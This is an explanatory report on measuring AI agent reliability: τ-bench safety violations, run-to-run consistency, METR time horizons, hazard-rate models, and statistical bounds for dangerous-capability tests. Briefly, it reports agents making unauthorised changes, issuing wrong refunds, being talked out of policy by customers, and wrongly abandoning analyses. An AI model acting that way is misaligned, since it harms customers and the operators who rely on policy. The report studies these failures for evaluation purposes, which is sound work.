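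Recent models broke fewer rules in the τ-bench safety tests, which checked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks and agents being talked out of a policy by customers. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across the models, and severe violations were rare. Each agent's safety score is 1 minus the product of its violation rate and the average severity of its violations, with low severity counted as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1.

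A high safety score can hide a serious violation. *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, on the study's results site, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), reports a safety score of 0.962. The model broke a rule in 6.4% of cases, with an average severity of 0.6. Low- and medium-severity violations alone cannot average more than 0.5, so at least one violation must have been high-severity. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare but serious harm.

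The researchers acknowledge most of the study's limits. They used two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and another scaffold might give different results. The language model GPT-4o judged the rule violations and may have misjudged some. Where an agent's model allowed it, the researchers switched off random word choice, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use than in these tests. They also acknowledge that the choice and weighting of metrics are partly subjective. The final version corrects an error in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, so figures quoted from the preprint may differ.

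### Why runs of the same task diverge

Removing the randomness in a model's word choice doesn't reliably make its results more consistent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this for three smaller computer-use models, and also eliminated the small numerical differences that usually remain. Pass^3, the share of tasks passed in all three runs, rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Even with the randomness removed, OpenCUA passed 25.9% of single runs but only 18.0% of tasks in all three. The remaining variation presumably came from the computer it was operating. In another test, cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

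Unclear instructions made more difference. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what the check would test, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% and Claude's from 61.2% to 67.3%, but Kimi's rose only from 35.7% to 38.2%. With up to five retries, Kimi's reached 63.4% when a simulated user explained what was wrong after a failed attempt, and 49.6% when the agent learned only that it had failed. Much of this gain comes from better information rather than steadier behaviour, because both the rewriting and the feedback drew on the benchmark's own check. A real user could give the same information only if they knew exactly what the finished work should look like.

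Lee proposes that runs fail because they drift from the usual way of solving a task. For each Toolathlon task, he identified the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. He then scored how closely each run's set of tools matched this list, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a model had both successful and failed runs on the same task, the successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average.

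The difference is small. Lee found that it was not statistically detectable halfway through the runs but was detectable three quarters of the way through, which counts against the idea that one early mistake decides the outcome. A call to an unusual tool also made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be to an unusual tool, a pattern that matters more as tasks get longer.

Lee calls the drift a cause of failure because the model and task are the same and only chance separates the runs. But a chance error, such as misreading a file, may come first, and the agent may then use unusual tools because it is already in trouble. A gap that appears late fits this explanation equally well. Lee suggests checking each run three quarters of the way through and restarting the third of runs that have strayed furthest, which he estimates would raise the success rate of the restarted runs by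 8.8 points. Restarting could help even if drift is only a symptom, but forcing an agent to use the usual tools might not. The check needs a record of earlier successes on the same task, which a company would have only for routine work.

### Raising consistency without adding capability

A change to an agent's scaffold may be enough to make it succeed more often on a task it sometimes solves. Agarwal and Jain (2026) tested this in *FIRE* on 87 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1. In one task, an agent did the difficult part, writing a working server and confirming that it responded. But because of how the agent had started the server, it shut down when the agent's session ended, and the check found nothing running.

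Agarwal and Jain, of the company Failproof AI, studied such failures and wrote rules for the scaffold. One rule applies to tasks whose description requires a server to stay available. If the agent tries to finish before starting the server independently of its own session and testing it in a separate step, the scaffold instructs it to do both. Most rules add an instruction like this, and two block a risky command, such as one that alters a damaged database before the agent has copied it. The rules don't change the model or contain any answers.

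Three versions of GPT-5.6 attempted each task twice with rules and twice without. For all three, the share of tasks passed on both attempts was higher with the rules.

| Model | Pass^2 without rules | Pass^2 with rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luna | 50.6% | 54.0% |
| Terra | 55.2% | 60.9% |
| Sol | 64.4% | 73.6% |

The share of tasks that Sol passed at least once changed by only 1.2 points, or one task, so the rules mostly helped Sol pass more consistently on tasks it already passed occasionally.

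An agent might also improve simply because an interruption makes it look again. To test this, Agarwal and Jain ran Terra on the 14 tasks to which its rules applied, with two attempts per task under each of five conditions. Terra passed 17 of 28 attempts with the real rules and 11 without rules. It passed 10 with generic review messages at the same moments, 11 with a standing instruction to verify its work, and 12 with a general request to reconsider. With the real rules, Terra took the step required by the rule in 22 of the 24 attempts that the researchers could score automatically, compared with at most 14 under any other condition.

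The behaviour clearly changed, but the evidence for higher success rates is weaker. In the main planned comparison, the real rules produced a gain of 25 points over generic messages given at the same moments, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 46. If the content of the rules made no difference, a gain that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The rules also came from failures on the same benchmark and are matched to tasks by phrases in the task description, so they may help less at a company that words its requests differently.

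Whether the rules add capability depends partly on how capability is defined. An instruction to start a server outside the current session gives the model technical advice, even if the model could have worked it out. This differs from an increase in capability because the agent had already solved these tasks on some attempts, or had produced a working solution before losing it.

Instructions meant to change an agent's general behavior can cause new failures. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models industrial data-analysis tasks in which the agent had to stop or change course if its own checks showed that the data were unsuitable. On the first attempt, the highest-ranked agent did so correctly in only 23% of these cases. When the instructions said that stopping was allowed, the figure rose to 79%, but the agent correctly continued in only 67% of cases, down from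 82%. A company that adds such an instruction after a bad analysis could end up with an agent that more often abandons analyses it should finish.

### Whether better models make reliability redundant

Some people may see no need to measure reliability separately, because a sufficiently capable agent would also be consistent. An agent that passes every task on every attempt has a pass^k of 100% for any k and can safely report full confidence. If models keep improving, inconsistency should disappear by itself.

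Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent with perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until agents reach perfect accuracy, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are and how well they handle a customer's rewording of a request.

The possible range of pass^k at each accuracy level shows how close to perfect an agent must be before the objection holds.

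| Average success rate | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1.7% | 60% |
| 80% | 16.8% | 80% |
| 90% | 43.0% | 90% |
| 95% | 66.3% | 95% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 99% |

An agent with 99% accuracy is certain to be fairly consistent, so the objection begins to hold before accuracy is perfect, but accuracy of 80% or 90% guarantees very little consistency. An agent needs an average success rate of 98.7% to guarantee a pass^8 of 90%, and the best agent on the cleaned τ-bench tasks has a rate of 83.1%.

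Below that level, a gain in capability between two generations of one model raised accuracy much more than outcome consistency. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% for the older model, while GPT-5.5 has 79.5% on the same tasks. Outcome consistency rose from 0.795 to 0.829. The published figures are consistent with three runs of each of the 26 tasks, so it is possible to estimate how many tasks each model always, sometimes or never solved.

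| Result in three runs | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always solved | 12 or 13 tasks | 18 or 19 tasks |
| Sometimes solved | 6 tasks | 5 tasks |
| Never solved | 7 or 8 tasks | 2 or 3 tasks |

Greater capability made the agent more dependable. GPT-5.5 solved about 70% of the tasks every time, compared with about half for GPT-5.2. Outcome consistency barely reflects this gain, because the tasks that GPT-5.2 always failed already counted as consistent. The number of tasks solved only some of the time barely changed, and with so few tasks, a difference of one could be chance. An airline that switched to GPT-5.5 could give the agent more kinds of request, but there would still be about as many kinds that it handles correctly only some of the time.

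## Success as tasks get longer

Success rates usually fall as tasks get longer. For example, an agent that reliably changes one flight may fail to rebook a group of 40 passengers. How fast success rates fall depends on whether the agent can repair its mistakes and whether the longer tasks are also harder in other ways.

### Compounding over steps

The simplest rule treats a task as a chain of n steps. If each step succeeds with probability r, and one failed step ruins the task, then

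success = r^n

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. To complete the 100-step task 99% of the time, it would need to get 99.99% of its steps right.

The rule assumes that steps fail independently. Suppose an agent understands the refund policy in half of its runs and makes no mistakes in them. In the other half, it misreads the policy and gets 2% of its steps wrong. Its average reliability per step is 99%, but it completes 100 steps in 57% of runs, not the 37% that the rule predicts, because the mistakes are concentrated in the same runs. Dependence can also lower success. If early mistakes make later ones more likely, a value of r measured on short tasks will be too high for long ones.

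The other assumption is that the agent never repairs an error. If an agent makes a mistake on one step in 100 but fixes nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that agents have become better at this. The researchers, who work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, read a sample of failed runs by two models. In 12 of 31 failed runs, a GPT-4 model failed because it repeated an action that had already failed, while the later model o1 did so in only two of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because o1 could solve more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones.

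Some mistakes, such as sending a customer's records to the wrong address, can't be repaired. The compounding rule therefore suits chains of irreversible actions better than work that the agent can revise before anyone uses it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Counting steps is an awkward way to measure a task's length because two agents may divide the same task differently. METR instead uses the time a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which its fitted success rate equals a stated level, such as 50%. The horizon refers to human working time, so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may finish or fail a two-hour task in ten minutes.

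Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies much faster.

Professionals with about five years' relevant experience attempted most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers used their own estimates. They then ran each agent about eight times on each task, scored each run as a success or a failure, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

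success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the success rate is 50%), and β sets how steeply success falls as t grows. The success rate is 80% when (t/h)^β equals one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

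Across the models in the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Kwa and colleagues did not have enough data to measure a 95% horizon with confidence, although much unattended work would require at least 95% reliability.

A horizon also depends on whose working time is used to measure task length. When METR timed people fixing problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. The agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. A job that takes a company's experienced staff 20 minutes may therefore be a much longer task on METR's scale.

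### Current horizons and the end of the scale

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models. The new estimates mostly fell within the earlier margins of error. Horizons have grown quickly since the first paper, which estimated about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR's page of current values, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

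METR states on the same page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, testers need enough tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and METR has few tasks above 16 hours. The figure for Mythos is therefore a minimum set by the test and gives an assessor no upper limit on what the model can do. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that METR's plot ended with Mythos in May 2026. They also point out that longer tasks, if METR could build them, might not follow the pattern of the existing ones.

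The 80% horizons of recent models have grown much less than their 50% horizons. The table uses curves from *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), which fitted them to METR's public data. The last two columns follow from each curve's slope.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 h 38 min | 55 min | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 54 min | 52 min | 5.6 |
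| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7 h 45 min | 63 min | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 4 min | 68 min | 9.8 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has about three times the 50% horizon of Gemini 3 Pro, but its 80% horizon is only 13 minutes longer. A company that needs an 80% success rate would gain far less from the newer model than the difference in 50% horizons suggests. These are rough estimates. Zhao's method differs from METR's and gives no margin of error for the slopes. It also estimates a horizon of 17 hours for GPT-5.2, which is beyond the range METR considers measurable.

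The shape of the curve relating task length to difficulty adds uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's formula with a more flexible one and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the flat part of the curve, a small change in success rate produces a large change in horizon, so an agent with a 15-minute horizon may be only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon.

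### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

METR's curve describes how success falls with length without explaining why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an explanation based on the hazard, the rate at which an agent that has not yet failed fails as the task goes on. If the hazard is constant, each additional minute of human time carries the same risk, and

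success = 0.5^(t/h)

The 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. This is the compounding rule applied to minutes instead of steps. Ord found that this rule fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

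Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested the same formula on 50 problems that combine mathematics and programming. It fitted most of the 22 model setups well, with a median R² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit. But each fit used at most six data points and excluded groups of problems that the model never solved. Holmes and Schmitt also note that these problems often depend on a single mathematical insight. A curve of this shape can therefore appear even without a long chain of steps in which errors could accumulate.

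Human results did not fit a constant hazard. The people METR tested succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. Under a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the data may combine people of different ability.

Ord changed his mind about agents in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to the same data. This curve has an additional parameter, k, for how the hazard changes:

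success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gives a typical value of about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, and concludes that an agent's hazard probably falls as it works.

The choice of curve makes a large difference far from the 50% point. The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

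| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's formula, β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% horizon | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 3 h |
| 90% horizon | 1 h 49 min | 31 min | 1 h 20 min |
| 99% horizon | 10 min | 37 seconds | 7 min |
| Success on a 120-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |

A company that needs 99% reliability could give this agent ten-minute jobs if the hazard is constant, but only jobs of about half a minute under the Weibull curve. For long tasks, the Weibull curve predicts the higher success rate. If a harmful project would take an expert three working weeks, an assessor would estimate the agent's chance of completing it as one in 1,000 under a constant hazard and one in 16 under the Weibull curve.

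METR's data can't settle which curve is right. Ord reports that METR's formula fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Running the agents more often on METR's shortest tasks might not help much. The tasks under a minute are single-step questions, and Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates between these and the longer tasks, so one curve may not fit both groups.

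### What the curve cannot show

Even a perfectly measured curve would not show that the hazard falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard in every task, with a half-life of ten hours on half the tasks and one hour on the other half. Its overall success rate falls by 28% over the first hour of task length but by only 7% between 10 and 11 hours. The hazard appears to fall because nearly all successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

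Zhao's preprint, published in November 2026, proves a general version of this point. When β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant but different hazards can produce METR's curve exactly, and so can tasks whose hazards rise. With a β of 0.8, the curve is the same whether k within each task is 0.8, 1 or 2, provided that difficulty varies between tasks in the right way. The curve therefore shows only that k is at least β. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard, but fitting a Weibull curve to all the results gave a k of 0.53.

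This ambiguity applies to the 2025 results because their 80% horizons are at most a quarter of their 50% horizons, which makes β 1 or less. Hamilton's estimates are therefore compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise. Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and that he checked the proofs himself.

Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. Under a constant hazard, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a two-hour task, because both require two hours without a failure. If the hazard rises, the second hour of a long task is riskier than the first hour of a new run, so two successes on the short task are more likely than one on the long task. Zhao calculates that a task must be 2^(1/k) times as long for its single-run success rate to drop to pass^2, the chance of succeeding twice, on the original task. A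 factor below 2 therefore indicates a rising hazard.

In METR's older data, GPT-5 was about as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a 74-minute task (95% interval roughly 65 to 87 minutes), a factor of about 1.23. The factor is so low because repeated runs of the same task usually have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs had the same result in 83% of sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if tasks of equal length were equally hard.

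Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older data, the intervals for all five leading models indicated a rising hazard. Runs started together may agree because they share a technical fault, but the result held when he compared only runs started at different times. In the newer data, the intervals indicated a rising hazard for nine of ten leading models, but for none when he included only tasks whose lengths were measured by timing people.

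The calculation depends on several assumptions, including that difficulty varies by the same amount at every task length and that METR's formula describes the overall curve. Interpreting k as a change during a task also requires assuming that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a two-hour task, which is doubtful because a two-hour programming task may require a more complicated design from the start. A high k may then mean only that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. Zhao concludes that telling these explanations apart requires experiments with the same task at several lengths.

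A company can use the curve to predict average success on similar tasks without resolving this dispute, at least near the middle of the curve. The cause of failures matters more when the company tries to prevent them. If mistakes accumulate, the company should add checks late in the task or divide the work into shorter parts. If some tasks are too hard for the agent, the company should identify them before the agent starts.

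### Length in different kinds of work

The time a task takes a person predicts an agent's success better in some kinds of work than in others. *Beyond pass@1*, a study from April 2026, tested ten open-weights models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. It covers 23,392 runs, with three attempts per task in each of two scaffolds. In the simpler scaffold, the average success rate was 76% on tasks that take a person up to 5 minutes, 60% on those that take 5 to 30 minutes, 51% on those that take 30 to 120 minutes and 52% on longer tasks.

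Results differ sharply between the three kinds of work, which the averages don't show. The scores in the next table include partial credit for completed parts of a task, so they are higher than success rates.

| Kind of work | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
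| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

One likely reason is that human time is a poor measure of the number of steps an agent takes. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because the person spends much of that time reading, which an agent can do in one call. Software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25 calls. If every call were 97% reliable, the compounding rule would give a success rate of 83% for six calls and 54% for 20.

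The models also had different strengths. On tasks over 30 minutes, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 68% of web research runs but only 12% of software runs. GLM-4.5 Air did better in software, where it succeeded in 77% of runs, than in web research, where it succeeded in 50%. An assessor who knew only their software results would underestimate Llama on long research tasks and overestimate GLM.

The figures in *Beyond pass@1* do not support its claim that reliability falls faster than the compounding rule predicts. For the model Qwen3 30B, the paper treats tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long as those of up to 5 minutes. Under the rule, the model's 75.8% success rate on the short tasks then implies 33% on the long ones, compared with the 22% observed. But the long tasks take people at least six times as long, which implies a success rate of at most 19%. Measured in human time, success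 therefore fell more slowly than the rule predicts.

Some of the failures happened too early for accumulated errors to be a likely cause. GLM-4.5 Air's runs ended before it had completed the first part of the task 1% of the time on the shortest tasks and 25% of the time on the longest. This suggests that many long tasks were harder from the beginning, although the first part of a long task may also be longer. The test setup also contributed to the decline by stopping any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, a limit that long tasks are more likely to reach.

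On tasks over 30 minutes, a scaffold that gave agents a place to keep notes lowered the partial-credit scores of six models and made little difference to the other four. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The proposed explanation is that writing notes and rereading them at every step used up steps and context that the agents needed for the task.

*Beyond pass@1* recommends dividing long tasks into short ones, and estimates that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 80% on the longest tasks to the 93% it achieves on the shortest. Division alone would not achieve this, because all the parts must succeed. If a long task is divided into four short ones, a 93% success rate on each gives about 75% overall, which is lower than the original 80%. Checking each part and retrying it once after a failure would raise the overall rate to about 98% if the two attempts were independent.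 Repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, so the real gain would probably be smaller, and a person would still have to handle any part that the agent always fails.

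## Estimating an upper bound from a finite number of runs

Risk assessors often care most about tasks that no agent has completed in testing. An agent that succeeds once in 15 attempts on average would still fail 30 runs in a row about one time in eight, so 30 failures do not show that an agent cannot do the task. An upper bound shows how high the true success rate could be, given the observed runs. It is easy to calculate when the runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not independent evidence about other tasks.

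### From a score to a bound

If x of n independent runs succeed, the score is x/n. The 95% upper bound is the success rate p at which x or fewer successes would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Clopper and Pearson published this exact method in 1934. The bound is the value of p that solves

Σ (n choose j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−j) = 0.05, summed over j from 0 to x

If no run succeeds, the equation reduces to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 30 runs, the bound is 9.5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

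| Independent runs | Rule of three | Exact bound, no success | Exact bound, one success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

A bound of 9.5% means that an agent with a higher success rate would have succeeded at least once in more than 95% of such tests. It does not mean that the agent probably succeeds 9.5% of the time.

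A few runs leave a wide range of possible success rates, even when some of the runs succeed. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs scores 30%, with a 95% upper bound of 61%. If the assessor also wants a lower limit, the 5% chance of error is split between the two limits, and the range is 7% to 65%.

The same calculation applies to a single task. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* points out that a task the agent solves in one run out of ten has a 43% chance of remaining unsolved after eight runs. If an agent fails a task in all eight runs, its true success rate on that task could still be as high as 31%. In *Bank-World*, Sol passed eight tasks on all eight attempts, but its true failure rate on any one of them could also be as high as 31%.

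### Repeated runs of the same tasks

Suppose the 30 failures came from ten runs of each of three tasks. If the assessor cares only about the average success rate on those three tasks, the bound of 9.5% still holds. If the assessor cares about a larger class of tasks, such as all the ways to break into a company's network, the 30 runs are weak evidence about the rest of the class, because the testers may have picked three unusually hard tasks.

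Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With M tasks drawn at random and N runs of each, the variance of the score is

variance = τ²/M + (μ(1 − μ) − τ²)/(MN)

Here μ is the average success rate over the class of tasks, and τ² is its variance across tasks. More runs per task shrink only the second term, and testers can reduce τ²/M only by adding tasks.

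The within-task correlation, ρ = τ²/(μ(1 − μ)), measures how alike repeated runs of a task are. It is 0 if all tasks are equally hard for the agent and 1 if the agent always or never solves each task. Substituting ρ into the variance shows that the MN runs carry as much information as a smaller number of independent runs:

effective runs = MN / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With three tasks, ten runs of each and a ρ of 0.5, the 30 runs count as about 5.5 independent runs. Using 5.5 in the formula for no successes raises the bound from 9.5% to about 42%. The table shows other ways to divide 30 runs when ρ is 0.5 and none succeeds.

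| Design | Effective runs | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 tasks, one run each | 30 | 9.5% |
| 10 tasks, three runs each | 15 | 18% |
| 3 tasks, ten runs each | 5.5 | 42% |
| 1 task, 30 runs | 1.9 | 79% |

Even unlimited runs on the three tasks would lower the bound only to 39%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that common statistical practice often overlooks the fact that runs are nested within tasks, which can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

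When every run fails, testers cannot estimate ρ from their own results, because the results do not vary between tasks or between runs and the formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero. In the example with three tasks, the bound could be anywhere from 9.5% (if ρ is 0) to 63% (if ρ is 1).

Testers can take a value for ρ, the correlation between runs on the same task, from tasks that the agent sometimes solves. In Lee's Toolathlon results, two runs of the same model on the same task disagreed about 15% of the time. Independent runs would have disagreed 36% of the time, which implies a ρ of about 0.6. But a correlation measured on easier tasks may not apply to hard ones.

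The 42% is also an approximation, because the exact bound depends on how success rates vary between tasks as well as on ρ. If the rates follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, the bound is 31%. If some tasks are impossible and the agent solves the others about 73% of the time, the bound is 46%.

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, gave an agent based on GPT-5 five research tasks from recent machine-learning papers and ran it three times on each. The agent beat the existing methods it was given in only one of 15 runs (6.7%), though in that run it also beat the original paper's solution. The upper bound on its success rate is 28% if the runs are independent, but about 42% if ρ is 0.5. In *ResearchGym*, "ceiling" means the best result measured in several runs, not an upper bound on the success rate.

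### Tasks that no agent has finished

Showing directly that an agent succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts would take almost 3,000 independent runs without a success. ResearchGym's tasks take 12 to 24 hours and cost $10 to $20 per run, so 3,000 runs would cost about $30,000 to $60,000. Testers can instead extend a curve fitted to shorter tasks, but different curves give very different answers far from the data. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues introduced two methods that work with the difficult task itself.

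Their milestone method divides the task into stages that the agent must pass in order. Testers start the agent at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, and measure how often it passes. They then multiply the results:

P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(last stage, given all earlier ones)

An agent that passes each of four stages 20% of the time completes the whole task about once in 625 attempts. Ten runs of the whole task would almost certainly produce no successes, but ten runs of each stage would produce about two successes per stage. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that the milestone estimate, which multiplies the stage success rates together, varies no more from test to test than a direct estimate with the same number of runs per stage, provided that the stages together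 make up the task.

The method gives a low bound even if the agent fails every stage. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, which was to implement a paper, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, 40 failures on the whole task would put the upper bound on the success rate at 8.8%. With the 40 failures spread evenly over four stages, the worst case is an 8.8% chance of passing each stage, which gives a 0.006% chance of passing all four, or about one in 16,600. Both bounds use 40 failures, so the reduction by a factor of more than 1,400 comes entirely from the assumption that the agent must pass four separate stages.

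Expert-guided best-of-N sampling is meant for tasks that an agent cannot complete even in stages. At each step, the agent generates N possible actions, and the testers sort them from most to least probable according to the model. An expert picks the first one that would make progress. If the expert picks number i in the list, the step contributes a factor of 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The product of these factors over all the steps is the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone.

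### How both methods performed when the answer was known

Højmark and colleagues tested the methods on ten tasks that agents could sometimes complete, so they could compare the estimates with success rates measured in 100 full runs. Most of the tasks came from GAIA, and each required completing several steps in sequence. GPT-4o attempted six and the weaker GPT-3.5 attempted four. For the milestone method, the agent made 100 attempts at each stage, and for best-of-N, an expert guided three runs of each task.

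The milestone method worked well when the researchers counted a run as successful only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone. The measured success rate was then outside the method's 97.5% interval for one of the ten tasks. When they counted every run with a correct final answer as successful, the measured rate was outside the interval for seven tasks, and the milestone estimate was too low for all ten. The table shows six of the tasks, with success rates based on the final answer.

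| Task | Success rate in full runs | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of milestone estimate | Best-of-N estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modify a program, run it and modify it again | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 79% | 39% | 48% | 0.4% |
| Write three linked scripts | 76% | 67% | 75% | 14% |
| Analyse a sales file | 95% | 77% | 84% | 5.5% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 65% | 0.2% |
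| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 97% | 0.4% |

Some of the seven misses may be due to chance, because a success rate measured over 100 runs is uncertain by several points. The rate for the linked scripts exceeded the limit by less than one point. The freon miss is too large to be explained by chance. In about a third of the runs, the agent reached the correct final answer without submitting the right answer at every milestone. An assessor who relied on milestones for a dangerous task would overlook this kind of success, and real tasks usually offer more alternative routes than these tasks, which were designed to be sequential.

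Best-of-N underestimated the success rate on every task because its formula halves the estimate at each step, even if the agent needs no help. For the eight-step doubling task, the formula gives (1/2)^8, or 0.4%, if the expert accepts the agent's first suggestion at every step. This matches the published estimate, but the agent completed the task 96% of the time. Adding a trivial step, such as printing "hello world" at the end, would halve the estimate again without making the task noticeably harder. Højmark and colleagues conclude that no general conversion from the amount of expert help to a success rate can be accurate.

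Only the program-modification task had a success rate below 25%, so the test gives little evidence of how well the methods estimate rare successes, which is what Phuong and colleagues designed them to do. On that task, the milestone estimate was too low by a factor of about 30, and underestimates like this can make a dangerous agent look safe.

### Many attempts and saved progress

A bound on the success rate of a single attempt can be misleading if the agent will have many attempts. An agent that fails 30 independent runs of a task could have a true success rate of 9.5%, which would give it a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 30. For milestone bounds, it also matters whether a failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning. For example, an agent that has obtained a password still has it after failing at the next stage.

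*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) shows how to bound the chance of success over a series of attempts, where each attempt is one try at a single milestone. If every milestone has a small success probability p and failure sends the agent back to the start, the chance of completing k milestones within B attempts is roughly B·p^k. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance is roughly (Bp)^k/k!, which grows much faster with B.

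The record of 40 failures by the Gemini models is enough to show, at 97.5% confidence, that an agent that loses its progress has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports the 1% limit for only ten attempts, and the chance of completing the task within 100 attempts could be as high as 98%.

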